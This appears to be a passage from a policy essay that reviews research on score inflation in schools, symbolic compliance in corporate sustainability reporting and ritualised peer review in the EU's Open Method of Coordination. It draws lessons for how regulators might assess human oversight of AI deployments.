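Narrow preparation for a test is harder to detect than the other tactics because the answers are genuine and no pupils are left out. A test has only a few dozen questions, but its results are used to measure knowledge of the whole subject. Teachers who know which topics and formats come up each year can drill those, and scores then rise faster than knowledge. Jacob defines score inflation in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* as gains on a "high-stakes" exam that outpace gains on a "low-stakes" one.

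Researchers detect score inflation by comparing the official score with an audit measure, a second measure of the same thing with no consequences attached. If pupils gained 10 points on the state exam but only 4, on the same scale, on a mathematics test that nobody had prepared them for, the natural interpretation would be that about 4 points of the gain were learning and 6 were inflation. Learning more mathematics should raise both scores, whereas practising question types common on the state exam mainly raises the state exam score. Teachers also have no reason to coach for the other test or falsify its results.

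That reading assumes that the two tests cover similar material and that pupils' effort on each stays steady. Pupils may not try very hard on a test with no stakes, but if that was always true, it does not affect the comparison, which is between gains. If they start trying harder on the official exam alone, the gap widens even without coaching.

In the United States the usual audit measure is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of pupils and has no consequences for their schools. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) used NAEP to check the large gains on the Texas state exam. The researchers, who worked at the research institute RAND, had become suspicious because state scores related oddly to scores on tests that RAND had given to some Texas pupils. On NAEP, Texas had improved significantly more than the nation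 in fourth-grade mathematics, but by less than on its own exam.

The paper came out two weeks before the presidential election in which Bush was running, and another RAND team had recently praised the state's NAEP results. A state can make real progress and still publish figures that exaggerate it, so the two are easier to reconcile on the main point than Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* suggests when it presents them as in direct conflict. Jacob later compared state exams with NAEP more widely and found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

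*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) examines the effects of Chicago's 1996 accountability reforms. Jacob had scores going back to 1990, and as he explains in Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, he looked for a break in the trend and compared the city with other urban districts in Illinois and the Midwest. Scores on the high-stakes test rose relative to those districts, but the gains came largely from test-specific skills and greater effort by pupils, and scores on a low-stakes state exam showed no comparable improvement. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, preemptively held some back a year and spent less time on science and social studies, so the same schools used several of the tactics at once.

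The 2002 Chicago retest could not have detected score inflation caused by narrow test preparation. Jacob and Levitt repeated the same kind of test, so pupils drilled for it would have done just as well the second time. Detecting such inflation requires a different measure of the same ability.

Figlio and Getzler mention research on Virginia schools that, under threat of sanctions, tried to raise scores by changing their menus during testing periods to include more of the nutrients that briefly boost mental performance. An audit of the answer sheets, however thorough, would not detect this.

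### Evidence of real improvement

The best evidence in favour of NCLB also comes from NAEP. Some states had school accountability before 2002, and others got it only through the federal law. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, a working paper by Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, compared how NAEP scores changed in the two groups. Their fuller follow-up study, *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (2010), found gains in mathematics among younger pupils, especially those from disadvantaged backgrounds, but no evidence of improvement in reading. Coaching for state exams is unlikely to explain the gains, because NAEP is a separate test. If the law also added pressure in states that already had accountability, the comparison would understate its full effect.

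In a study hosted by Columbia Business School, other researchers used the fact that each state set its own targets, so a school on the borderline in one state would almost certainly have passed or failed in another. Pressure to meet the targets made teachers feel less secure in their jobs, and untenured teachers in the tested grades worked longer hours than their peers. The effects on pupils' low-stakes exam results and enjoyment of learning were neutral or positive, which is some evidence against the fear that pressure to improve a few numbers must damage everything else.

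Paying teachers for results has a less encouraging record. Issues in Science and Technology's *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?* reviews the TAP programme, which had reached more than 180 American schools by 2007. One evaluation found no significant effect even on the high-stakes tests. Another used a low-stakes mathematics test and found small gains in the lower grades, but the average effect across all grades was close to zero, at 0.01 standard deviations.

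Wales, by contrast, took pressure away from schools. In 2001 the Welsh government stopped publishing the school performance data used in "league tables", which rank schools by exam results, while England continued to publish it. *A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2013) compared how results changed in the two countries and found that school effectiveness in Wales fell markedly relative to England. Schools in the top quarter of the tables showed no effect. In the weakest quarter, pupils fell three grades behind their English peers on the GCSE, the exam taken at 16, according to *Abolishing league tables impacts results*, a report in the British education magazine Tes. Publishing the data, even without fines or closures, had apparently kept weaker schools working harder.

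But the league tables ranked schools by their GCSE results, so some of the fall could mean that Welsh schools had stopped gaming. Checking this requires a low-stakes test, and the nearest thing is PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. A short University of Bristol account of the research notes that Wales had slipped further behind since the 2006 round and scored worse than before in reading, mathematics and science. This makes a real decline more likely, though a drop after 2006 is weak evidence about a decision taken in 2001. The Tes column *It is perilous to say league tables improve results* objected to the study's framing, arguing that academics influence such debates through the questions they leave out. The objection is reasonable in that exam grades are only part of what parents want from a school, but it does not explain why grades fell most where schools were weakest.

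Gaming alone is therefore no reason to drop an indicator, but without NAEP nobody could have told the real gains from the inflated ones. The table below lists how each school tactic might appear in reports on AI use. Its last column is conjecture based on the school evidence and does not describe anything deployers have been caught doing.

| Manipulation | What schools did | Likely form in reports on AI use |
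|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | Changed pupils' answers | Logging reviews that nobody carried out |
| Rounding up at a threshold | Found an extra point for pupils just short of 65 | Relabelling a few approvals as overrides to reach a required rate |
| Changing who counts | Moved weak pupils into exempt categories | Moving hard cases out of the reviewed pool, or adding easy ones |
| Concentrating effort near the line | Favoured pupils close to the pass mark | Helping only the teams that are just short of a target |
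| Narrow preparation | Drilled familiar question types | Training reviewers to spot only the kinds of error that auditors test for |
| Boosting performance for the day | Changed menus during testing | Adding reviewers only in the weeks that the regulator samples |

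## How reports stand in for conduct: sustainability reporting

Most of the school tactics changed a number or what it was based on. But an organisation can also satisfy its overseers through symbolic compliance, in which it reports every number correctly without changing its conduct. Sociologists have been trying to explain this since the 1970s. Companies' reports on their environmental and social conduct are a useful test case, because outsiders can sometimes measure the companies' pollution themselves.

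### Why organisations adopt forms they barely use

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their departments, job descriptions and written procedures because the public, the professions and the courts regard them as proper. Earlier theorists had assumed that these structures exist because they help to coordinate the work, but researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules and that many decisions had no effect. A company with a safety department looks responsible and has an answer to a charge of negligence, whether or not the department prevents accidents. Looking responsible brings support and money, which help the company survive.

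The approved structures often fit the work badly because general rules have to cover different cases, and close inspection would only record the mismatch. So organisations separate their official structure from their daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep the goals vague and avoid data on results, as when hospitals try to ignore their cure rates. Inspections still take place, but as ceremonies. Everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly and tactfully overlooks signs to the contrary. Outside supporters do the same, so official reports can differ greatly from practice even if nobody lies.

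Meyer and Rowan expected this mostly where results are hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect and condemn a car more easily than they can discredit a high-school graduate. The results of human oversight of AI are probably also hard to judge.

They did not regard decoupling as simply bad. It lets staff deal sensibly with cases the rule-makers did not foresee. People who publicly commit to a policy also often work behind the scenes to make it succeed, so a policy adopted for show may eventually have some effect. The paper is a theory with illustrations, though, and gives no way to predict how large the gap between policy and practice will be in a particular organisation.

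Vague laws give organisations more room for symbolic compliance. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a podcast episode on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, explains that the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide for themselves what compliance meant. Dobbin and Sutton studied 279 organisations and found that this law and later ones on safety and benefits led employers to set up departments to manage compliance. As the departments became established, middle managers stopped connecting them with the law and defended them as good business.

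In *Working law*, Edelman argues that many of the resulting policies were largely symbolic. Nearly all American companies now have rules against discrimination, but women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs, and tend to earn less. She adds that judges eventually adopted companies' ideas of compliance, treating a written policy or a diversity course as a sign of fair treatment without asking whether it worked. If she is right, a vague rule can become weaker with use, because those who enforce it learn what it means from those who must obey it. The EU AI Act requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence and training, and a regulator who accepted a course certificate as proof would repeat the judges' mistake.

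Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two gaps that earlier writers tended to conflate. The first is between policy and practice, as when the employment office's rules tell caseworkers to read each file before approving a recommendation and the caseworkers don't. The second is between practice and result, as when caseworkers read every file carefully but still miss most of the system's mistakes, perhaps because the file lacks the information they need to spot them. Bromley and Powell saw growing pressure on organisations to follow their own policies. This pressure narrows the first gap, but it may leave an organisation carrying out a procedure that achieves nothing.

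An inspector who sat beside the caseworkers would notice if they skipped the files, but could watch for a month without discovering that careful reading was useless, because that requires data on how many mistakes get through. The remedies for these two problems can also conflict. Strictly enforcing detailed rules makes people follow the procedure, but it also stops an office from dropping a procedure that doesn't suit its cases.

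### Publishing the harmless figures

A company can mislead readers with a report in which every figure is true. Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, a study they published with a third author, Zhou, in 2016, measured how often this happened. They covered 4,750 listed companies with headquarters in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. A data firm called Trucost had worked out which pollutants and resources were relevant to each company and estimated the damage from each in money. The researchers could then calculate

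selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators published − share of total damage that those indicators cover.

In one example, a railway publishes 22 of its 27 indicators, or 81%, but those 22 cover only 51% of the damage it does. The railway scores 0.30, and anyone who only counted the indicators in its report would think it more open than it is. A company that published only its worst pollutant would score below zero.

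Both groups of companies tended to publish the figures that mattered more, so greenwashing of this kind was not the norm. The average score was about −0.05 for companies listed only in their home country and −0.11 for those also listed abroad. Companies that did more damage were less selective. A company one standard deviation worse than average scored about 0.10 lower, nearly half the typical spread in scores. Marquis and Toffel think this is because heavy polluters expect to be watched and fear being caught. In support, they found the pattern was stronger in countries with more environmental groups and firmer civil liberties, although neither made a detectable difference by itself.

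The way the measure is calculated may explain part of the result. Greenhouse gases cause most of the damage from a cement works, so a cement company that published only its greenhouse gas figure would look very open. Trucost also estimated damage using each company's revenue in each industry, not measurements at its plants. The method is still a good one for regulators to borrow. It requires someone other than the reporting organisation to list everything that could have been reported and how much each item matters.

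### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results companies should achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without stating how much, so a company could arguably meet it by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and their chief executives signed the results, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member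 for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that federal law already required every sizeable plant to send to the Environmental Protection Agency, so they did not need the members' self-assessments. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

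Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that method relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were more confident that the programme did no good than that it did harm. They suggested that membership could act as a smoke screen, since careful and careless firms looked alike once they had signed the same code.

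In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that improvement might have been slow because firms that found pollution hard to cut had joined for help. They also doubted the output data that King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size, because a plant whose production fell by 20% might record the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Their own approach used facts about a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might draw Dow into the programme but should not by itself change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. The approach fails if cleaner technology spreads between plants, and they tested for that. They found that members' plants did no better than comparable plants outside the programme, and some results suggested that they did worse. The researchers later estimated that members' plants produced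 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year.

These findings concern Responsible Care before 2002, when it did not yet require outside certification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King writes that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. He also cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's work with helping to improve Responsible Care. A code for AI deployers that asked for an oversight officer, a training plan and a yearly self-assessment would have much in common with the pre-2002 version of Responsible Care, which failed.

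### Six ratings of the same company

Reports can influence conduct only if somebody can tell a good one from a bad one. Many investors leave this to agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between any two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. Agreement was weakest on governance, where the correlation averaged 0.30.

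To find out why, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories. Differences in weighting explained only 6% of the disagreement. Another 38% came from differences in scope, as when one agency counted lobbying and another ignored it. The other 56% came from measuring the same thing in different ways. One agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. There was also a halo effect, in which a company that did well with an agency in one category tended to do well with the same agency in the others.

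When agencies disagree, a company gets mixed signals about what to improve and less reward for improving it. A chief executive whose pay depends on one agency's rating could, as Berg and colleagues put it, "hit the target" but "miss the point". Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making every agency use the same formula, because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. They also find some real information in the ratings despite the noise. The 2022 paper identifies benefits in harmonising what companies disclose. The two positions are broadly compatible: companies should publish the same data, and several independent judges should interpret it.

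Reports on human oversight could easily produce the same confusion. Three regulators might all say they were measuring an office's oversight, though one used its override rate, another its hours of training and a third complaints from its clients.

### When disclosure cut emissions

In 2013 the United Kingdom began requiring listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The rule did not require anyone to emit less, but *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that emissions fell.

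They could check this without relying on the annual reports, because large industrial plants in Europe already had to submit verified emissions figures to the EU carbon market's register. The researchers traced each plant to its ultimate owner and followed it over ten years around the date of the new rule. They compared plants owned by UK-listed companies, including plants elsewhere in Europe, with plants owned by listed companies from other EU countries. After the rule took effect, the companies subject to it cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Their emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10%, so they were not simply producing less. Their gross margins did not change significantly.

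The size of the effect is surprising because the rule revealed little new information. Anyone could already have looked up the plants in the register and added up their emissions, and more than two thirds of the companies were voluntarily reporting figures to the Carbon Disclosure Project (CDP), which collects such information worldwide. The rule put the total in a document that investors already read. Downar and colleagues describe the effect as a "pillory". They mention a similar case in the United States, where mine safety improved after mining companies had to repeat in their annual reports the accidents and safety citations that a government agency already had on record.

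The 2013 rule also introduced other environmental reporting, which may have contributed to the reductions. The researchers had no data on plants outside Europe, and a company can cut its own emissions by buying goods it used to make. This loophole is large because emissions elsewhere in a company's value chain average 11.4 times those from its own operations and purchased energy, according to 2021 *CDP* figures quoted in *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*. Still, two other studies of the UK rule also found reductions. Downar and colleagues' evidence is the firmest of the three because it comes from the register, while the other two studies relied on self-reported or estimated emissions.

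Sorabh Tomar found a similar effect in the United States, where large plants had to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency but companies did not have to give a total in their annual reports. Emissions fell by about 8% after the figures became public, according to the version of his study published in 2023. Tomar had to estimate what plants emitted before the rule, so this number is less certain than the British one. He attributes much of the fall to benchmarking, because plants could now see how they compared with similar ones. Sabel and Zeitlin hope for much the same effect from peer review, though here plants needed only the published figures, not a meeting, to make the comparison.

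Since 2012, France has required companies with more than 500 employees to publish their emissions, a target for reducing them and a plan for reaching it. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (Bourveau, Garel and Romec, 2024) found that only 53% of 2,124 unlisted companies filed even one report between 2014 and 2021, although most should have filed at least two. Companies in carbon-intensive industries were the least likely to file. There was no fine for failing to file until the end of 2015, when it was set at €1,500, and the paper found no sign of active enforcement.

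The reports that companies did file show symbolic compliance. Of these, 97% contained an action plan for the company's direct emissions, but three quarters of those plans had no quantitative measure, only 17% of companies gave a time frame, and 2% mentioned an external audit. Emissions later fell more at companies whose plans included numbers. Bourveau and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since a company that files repeatedly and commits to figures under such a weak law probably wanted to cut emissions anyway.

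### Why some disclosure worked

Carbon emissions are unusually easy to report because engineers can calculate them from physical quantities, convert the various gases into one unit and have an outsider verify the total. Responsible Care had no comparable measure. A company's progress on "community awareness" has no unit, so two honest companies could describe it quite differently.

In France, however, a measurable quantity was not enough. The French rules gave little guidance on how to estimate emissions, and only about half of the reports explained how the company had calculated its direct emissions, so readers could not reliably compare companies. It is also unclear who was meant to read the reports. The companies in the study had no stock-market investors, and their reports were posted on an agency website that few people visit. By contrast, British companies reported their totals to shareholders,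 who could sell their shares, and American plants could look up their rivals' figures.

Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, and the French companies differed from the British ones in more than their audience. Stricter enforcement might have been enough by itself. But the mining case suggests that the audience matters separately, since the same accident figures had more effect once they appeared where investors would see them.

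In 2021, Christensen, Hail and Leuz reviewed the research on mandatory sustainability reporting. They saw potential benefits but expected these to depend heavily on the details of the standards and on enforcement. Bourveau and colleagues cite the review as support for saying that very little is known about how to design such rules, especially for unlisted firms.

AI regulators would start from a weaker position than carbon regulators did. There is no agreed unit for measuring human oversight and no public register to check a deployer's report against. The people with the most reason to read these reports, such as clients of an employment office, usually can't switch to another provider.

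### Europe narrows its rules

The EU tried to make reports comparable on a large scale with its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022. Companies would report against common standards on subjects from emissions to working conditions, and an outside auditor would check their reports. The first group, mostly large listed companies, reported in 2025 on the previous financial year. Around 50,000 companies were eventually due to do the same.

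Most of the companies the directive originally covered will never have to report under it. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting about 80% of them, and in April lawmakers postponed the start for those that had not yet reported. The final text, which the Council approved in February 2026, requires reports only from companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover. Lawmakers also dropped a plan to require a more demanding audit standard later.

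Supporters of the cuts argued that the rules had become a box-ticking exercise. They said companies were paying consultants to fill in hundreds of data points that few people would read, and passing the questions on to small suppliers even less able to answer them. Research on Responsible Care and the French action plans lends this some support, as it shows that organisations can comply extensively with little or no change in conduct.

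Opponents replied that this was a reason to ask better questions rather than exempt most companies from answering. The evidence on disclosure supports this. The French rules failed where companies could ignore them or answer without numbers, and a smaller set of verified figures would address that, while exempting companies would not. When reporting is effectively voluntary, as it was in France, the companies with the most to hide are the most likely to stay silent. The cost to small firms is a fair objection, but it applies much less to a company with 900 employees than to its suppliers. The Commission also made its proposal while the first reports were still coming out, too early for anyone to have measured their effect on conduct.

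Shorter standards might even improve reporting by the companies still required to report. Weaker auditing is harder to defend, although an audit is worth little when the company chooses and pays the auditor, as with pollution audits in Gujarat.

Language models will probably make the prose in reports easier to fake, while verified emissions totals stay as hard to fake as before. In the simple model of gaming above, an organisation games more when gaming takes less effort, and a language model can now draft a plausible action plan in seconds. A French company that filed a plan without numbers used to need someone to write it, so readers will now have even less reason to treat fluent text as a sign of effort. Regulators can use the same tools to search thousands of reports for copied passages or missing figures, but not to establish whether a well-written description is true. Deployers give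 descriptions of this kind in the AI Act's fundamental rights assessment.

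## How peer review becomes a ritual: the Open Method of Coordination

A well-written plan that no real action supports does limited harm if a knowledgeable reader asks what has changed since last year. European governments have read one another's employment plans since the late 1990s under the European Employment Strategy, the oldest example of the Open Method of Coordination (OMC). Their experience is among the longest available tests of whether such readers ask that question. In the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, governments declared employment a matter of common concern but would not let the EU impose employment policies on them, so they agreed on a procedure instead. Borrás and Radaelli think governments typically choose procedures when they disagree about what to do and who should decide.

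### The employment cycle

Sabato (2012), in *The Peer-Review Meetings in the European Employment Strategy*, describes a cycle that originally took a year and had five main steps:

1. Ministers from the member states, meeting in the Council, adopted common guidelines. The first set, for 1998, contained 19, on subjects such as employability and equal opportunities.
2. Indicators showed how far each country had got. In 2000 and 2001 EU leaders added targets for 2010: 70% of people of working age in employment, 60% of women and 50% of older workers. Each government was also supposed to set national targets that suited its starting point.
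3. Each government wrote a national action plan, reporting what it was doing about the guidelines.
4. Other governments and the European Commission reviewed the plans and discussed individual policies.
5. The Council could then address recommendations to a particular country, on a proposal from the Commission. A government that ignored them faced no legal or financial penalty.

The EU later simplified the cycle, cutting the guidelines to ten in 2003. In 2005 it merged them with its economic guidelines and moved to a three-year timetable, and the employment plan became a chapter in a broader National Reform Programme. According to Borrás and Radaelli, the 2005 reform also shifted work from group discussion to separate dealings between the Commission and each government, which left less room for peer review.

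### Two procedures called peer review

In the committee examination, sometimes called the Cambridge review, officials go through the employment plans of all the member states, and no government can opt out. The Employment Committee, made up of officials from national governments and the Commission, plays a central part. The results go into a joint report that compares the countries, and they can lead to recommendations.

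The peer-review meetings are voluntary. From 2005 there were six a year, each lasting a day and a half. At each meeting, a host government shows up to 12 other countries one policy that it considers a good example. Each country sends a government official and an independent expert. Commission staff and the consultants who organise the meeting also attend, but politicians do not. The host's expert writes a paper of up to 15 pages beforehand, and the visiting experts reply in up to five. The participants hear presentations, visit a place where the policy operates, talk in small groups and discuss whether the policy would work in their own countries. The consultants send round a short summary after a week and a longer one within a month. The Employment Committee receives a brief report, and no further action is required.

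A regulator of AI could easily set up a peer review in which participants only present good practice, and believe that it examines their performance. If employment offices took turns presenting their best use of AI, they would be holding peer reviews, but nobody would have examined how well any office's staff caught the system's mistakes.

### Ritualism in nursing homes

*Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) gives the clearest account of how oversight turns into ritual. It covers three decades of nursing-home inspection in the United States, England and Australia. It takes the concept of ritualism, which means following procedures while losing sight of their goal, from the sociologist Robert Merton.

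Inspectors had made staff at one American home add goals to residents' care plans, and staff wrote goals that were easy to meet. One plan said that a resident would smoke in the room only three days a week, and another that a resident would control "upset and demanding behavior" twice a day. Meanwhile, many residents had been getting their sleeping pills at 8 a.m. instead of 8 p.m. for three weeks, and a doctor and a pharmacist had signed blank medication sheets.

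The inspectors saw the home's faults and believed that it should probably close. But a lawyer had recently given them a gruelling time over another enforcement case, and they responded weakly because they did not want to repeat the experience. Ritualism can therefore set in among competent reviewers when acting on faults causes them more trouble than overlooking them.

Care plans and self-assessment can be useful. In good nursing homes, Braithwaite and colleagues watched staff of every rank sit down with a resident and family members to revise the plan. In their Australian data, homes' assessments of their own compliance had a correlation of 0.88 with the government's. The two sets of assessments therefore ranked homes in much the same order, though homes could all have rated themselves too generously.

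### Plans written for Brussels

Governments wrote their own employment plans. Radaelli (2003) observed in *The Open Method of Coordination* that such plans tend to be over-enthusiastic. Radaelli still considered it essential for governments to write them, because doing so creates political commitment, but also wanted more independent reporting.

Copeland and ter Haar (2011), in *The (In)Effectiveness of the European Employment Strategy*, coded the plans of ten member states from 2005 to 2009. Earlier researchers had warned that governments recycled existing programmes and played up whatever matched European priorities, partly to look like "good students" and avoid criticism. Copeland and ter Haar therefore assumed some exaggeration and tried to count each measure only in the year it began. Of the 1,051 entries that remained, 165 only acknowledged that a goal was important, 370 were preparations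 such as discussion papers, and 516 recorded an actual change, for instance to a law or a benefit level.

The plans had substance, but the changes mostly matched what governments already saw as priorities, as one would expect if officials had looked through existing policies for something to put under each heading.

The plans also had few readers at home. Borrás and Radaelli cite Sandra Kröger's research on a sister process for poverty and social exclusion. In France and Germany, only a small minority of those involved in social policy knew about the national plans, and the main reforms described in them had begun before the process existed. Borrás and Radaelli add that in many countries, reporting to the EU was separate from the general coordination of domestic policy. This resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, although here the report and the policy could both be sound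 and still have no effect on each other. Similarly, a compliance officer could write an accurate yearly report on an employment office's use of AI without any of the office's managers reading it.

### Showpieces and polite guests

The choice of policies limited what the voluntary meetings could reveal. Casey and Gold (2005), who studied the first three years of meetings, describe hosts showing visitors measures "whose success they wish to publicize". Sabato found that some hosts wanted "a sort of marketing". Other governments were reluctant to host because they did not want their policies reviewed, and Commission officials had to coax them. Some visitors attended to help out a host whose meeting had too few guests.

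The Commission looked for evaluation results or monitoring data on each policy, which gave visitors something to check. But if governments present only their apparent successes, visitors learn little about what fails. Some of those successes will also be due to luck, as when the office in the earlier example happened to catch eight of ten errors.

One government representative told Sabato that participants in the meetings tried to be "urbane and polite". They might dispute details in an expert's paper, but they never contested its overall findings. Courtesy is useful because a host under attack is unlikely to admit a problem. But participants also have a reason to go easy on each other, since visitors may host a later meeting and their own governments' plans go before the same committee. Sabato's six interviews are too few to show how much this incentive mattered.

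A larger study, paid for by the Commission, gives the idea some indirect support. *Analysis and Follow-up of Mutual Learning in the Context of Peer Review* (Public Policy and Management Institute and European Social Observatory, 2012) examined ten similar meetings on social policy and drew on 171 interviews. In some meetings nobody openly raised even the most glaring problems with the host's programme. But discussion was often frank, even at meetings that hosts had planned as showcases, and some hosts discovered that their best practice was not as good as they had assumed. Site visits often prompted new questions. Criticism frequently came from stakeholder organisations, which, unlike the visiting governments, had no national policy of their own for the host to criticise later.

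Even a frank discussion changes little unless the lessons reach people who can use them. Sabato warns that a lone official who learns something abroad may have little chance of influencing a ministry. PPMI and OSE found that lack of influence was only part of the problem. In most of their cases, visiting countries had sent people who knew the subject and were in a position to influence policy. But these people had few ways to pass on what they had learned beyond telling their colleagues, and they changed jobs often. Neither the host, the Commission nor the organisers followed up in any of the ten cases. The Commission once tried to arrange a follow-up, but member states were not interested.

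### Recommendations negotiated with their recipients

The recommendations were the Council's best chance to tell a government publicly that it was falling short. Copeland and ter Haar interviewed four EU officials in late 2010 to find out how the recommendations came about.

Country specialists in the Commission's employment department wrote the first drafts of the recommendations. Their colleagues then standardised the wording, taking care not to describe how serious a problem was, and gave each country a similar number of recommendations. The Commission's central secretariat then opened informal talks with each government about the number and wording of its recommendations. A government could ask for as many rounds of talks as it thought necessary. Finally, the Employment Committee and the Council approved the recommendations for all countries as a single document. In practice they decided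 by consensus, which gave every government an informal veto. One official said the agreed recommendations were always very different from the first draft.

From 2007 to 2009, France and the Netherlands, among the most active of the ten countries, received 11 and 10 recommendations, while Germany and Poland, among the least active, received 12 each. The number of recommendations was therefore almost useless for finding out which governments had the most to do.

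The recommendations covered 61 policy areas across the ten countries, and governments acted in 35 of them, a compliance rate of 57% that looked respectable. The United Kingdom acted in all three of its areas and Germany in one of six. Copeland and ter Haar had hoped this would be a demanding test, because recommendations are supposed to push governments beyond their own priorities. After the interviews, they concluded that the recommendations were little more than an extension of those priorities. The same doubt would apply if an AI deployer announced that it had accepted nearly all of its reviewers' findings after helping to decide what those findings were.

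### Targets and experiments

Borrás and Radaelli trace most of the method's problems to a mismatch between its purposes and its tools. When governments know what needs doing and each country's policy affects the others, the aim should be to make them act together, which requires close monitoring and some way of dealing with those that don't. When nobody is sure what works, the aim should be learning. The EU used the same tools for both. Targets, prescriptions and monitoring from the top hindered experimentation, yet the method also dealt poorly with governments that failed to do their part, partly because member states had vigorously rejected "naming and shaming".

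A target could discourage experiments, because a government that has to show progress towards 70% employment takes a risk by trying an unproven scheme and a further risk by reporting that it failed. In Sabel and Zeitlin's experimentalist cycle, though, reports of failure are among the most useful things a participant can offer. Borrás and Radaelli also cite research by Miriam Hartlapp, who found that governments often used the method's instruments in ways that favoured bargaining, whereas learning needs trust and open argument.

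For now, human oversight of AI is mostly a problem that people still need to learn how to solve. If a regulator set a target for override rates before anyone knew what a good rate was, an office that tried a new way of checking recommendations and saw its rate fall would have good reason to keep the result to itself. But a regulator could not compare offices without common measures, so the question is how to use indicators rather than whether to have them.

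### The case for the method

Zeitlin, who developed the theory of experimentalist governance with Sabel, has argued that the critics relied on thin and often outdated evidence. In his view, many of the harshest, including Radaelli in the 2003 report, had done no first-hand research on how the method worked in practice and read their own assumptions into the evidence. He made a similar complaint about official reviews. He said the group led by former Dutch prime minister Wim Kok, whose 2004 report helped bring about the 2005 reform, had not systematically examined the available evaluations, some of which were more positive.

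This is a fair criticism of some of the early work. Radaelli called the evidence preliminary at the time. Casey and Gold found little sign of systematic learning or serious efforts to copy other countries' programmes, but they covered only 1999 to 2001. The criticism applies much less to Copeland and ter Haar, who read five years of plans and interviewed officials who had worked on the recommendations.

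Governments also appear to have changed their thinking. Sabato summarises case studies, many from books that Zeitlin co-edited, in which national debates moved from reducing unemployment to raising the share of people in work, and from helping people after they lost their jobs to preventing long-term unemployment. According to the studies, the strategy also contributed to specific programmes, such as measures against unemployment in France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, and efforts to reduce gender and ethnic segregation in Denmark and Sweden. Several governments improved coordination between ministries or consulted more outside organisations.

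PPMI and OSE mention Hungary's Sure Start programme, which reflected a British programme of the same name discussed at a 2006 meeting. They found only two cases in which a meeting directly improved the host's own policy, in Ireland and Norway, both times very modestly. More often they found "mirror effects", in which officials revised their opinion of a policy after having to explain it to outsiders. In another 10 to 20 cases a year, a visiting government clearly said that it intended to use an idea. Stating an intention commits a government to little, however, and fewer than half of the participants agreed that the meetings had contributed to policy debate at home.

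Borrás and Radaelli's review of 52 widely cited articles shows a similar pattern. Of these, 25 reported information-sharing or learning as an effect, eight reported convergence between countries, and 14 found only "cheap talk", meaning words without action. An article could count under more than one heading, and the tally gives weak and strong studies equal weight. Still, the research offers far more support for learning among officials than for convergence of national policies.

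Results may also depend on how much a government has to lose. Deganis (2011), in *A Dialogue across Paradigms*, compared two subjects under the OMC while studying the Commission's power. On the quality of jobs, which was politically sensitive, governments behaved like negotiators protecting fixed interests. Shared ideas and norms had more influence on them when the subject was child poverty, which was less sensitive. With only two cases, other differences between the subjects may also have mattered. But if Deganis is right, AI deployers will discuss their mistakes more openly when they can't lose a contract or permission to use the system because of a poor review.

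Zeitlin has also defended the method's later form. After the euro crisis, the EU combined its economic, employment and social reviews in the European Semester, a yearly cycle of common priorities, national programmes and country-specific recommendations. Financial sanctions can back the recommendations in some areas, such as budget deficits. Critics feared that finance ministries would dominate the cycle and use it to cut welfare. In *Socializing the European Semester?*, Zeitlin and Vanhercke (2014) argue that the process became partly "socialized" from 2011. Monitoring and peer review intensified, the recommendations put more emphasis on social goals, and the employment and social protection committees gained influence. They attribute this partly to public anger at austerity and partly to officials in those committees learning to use the new rules.

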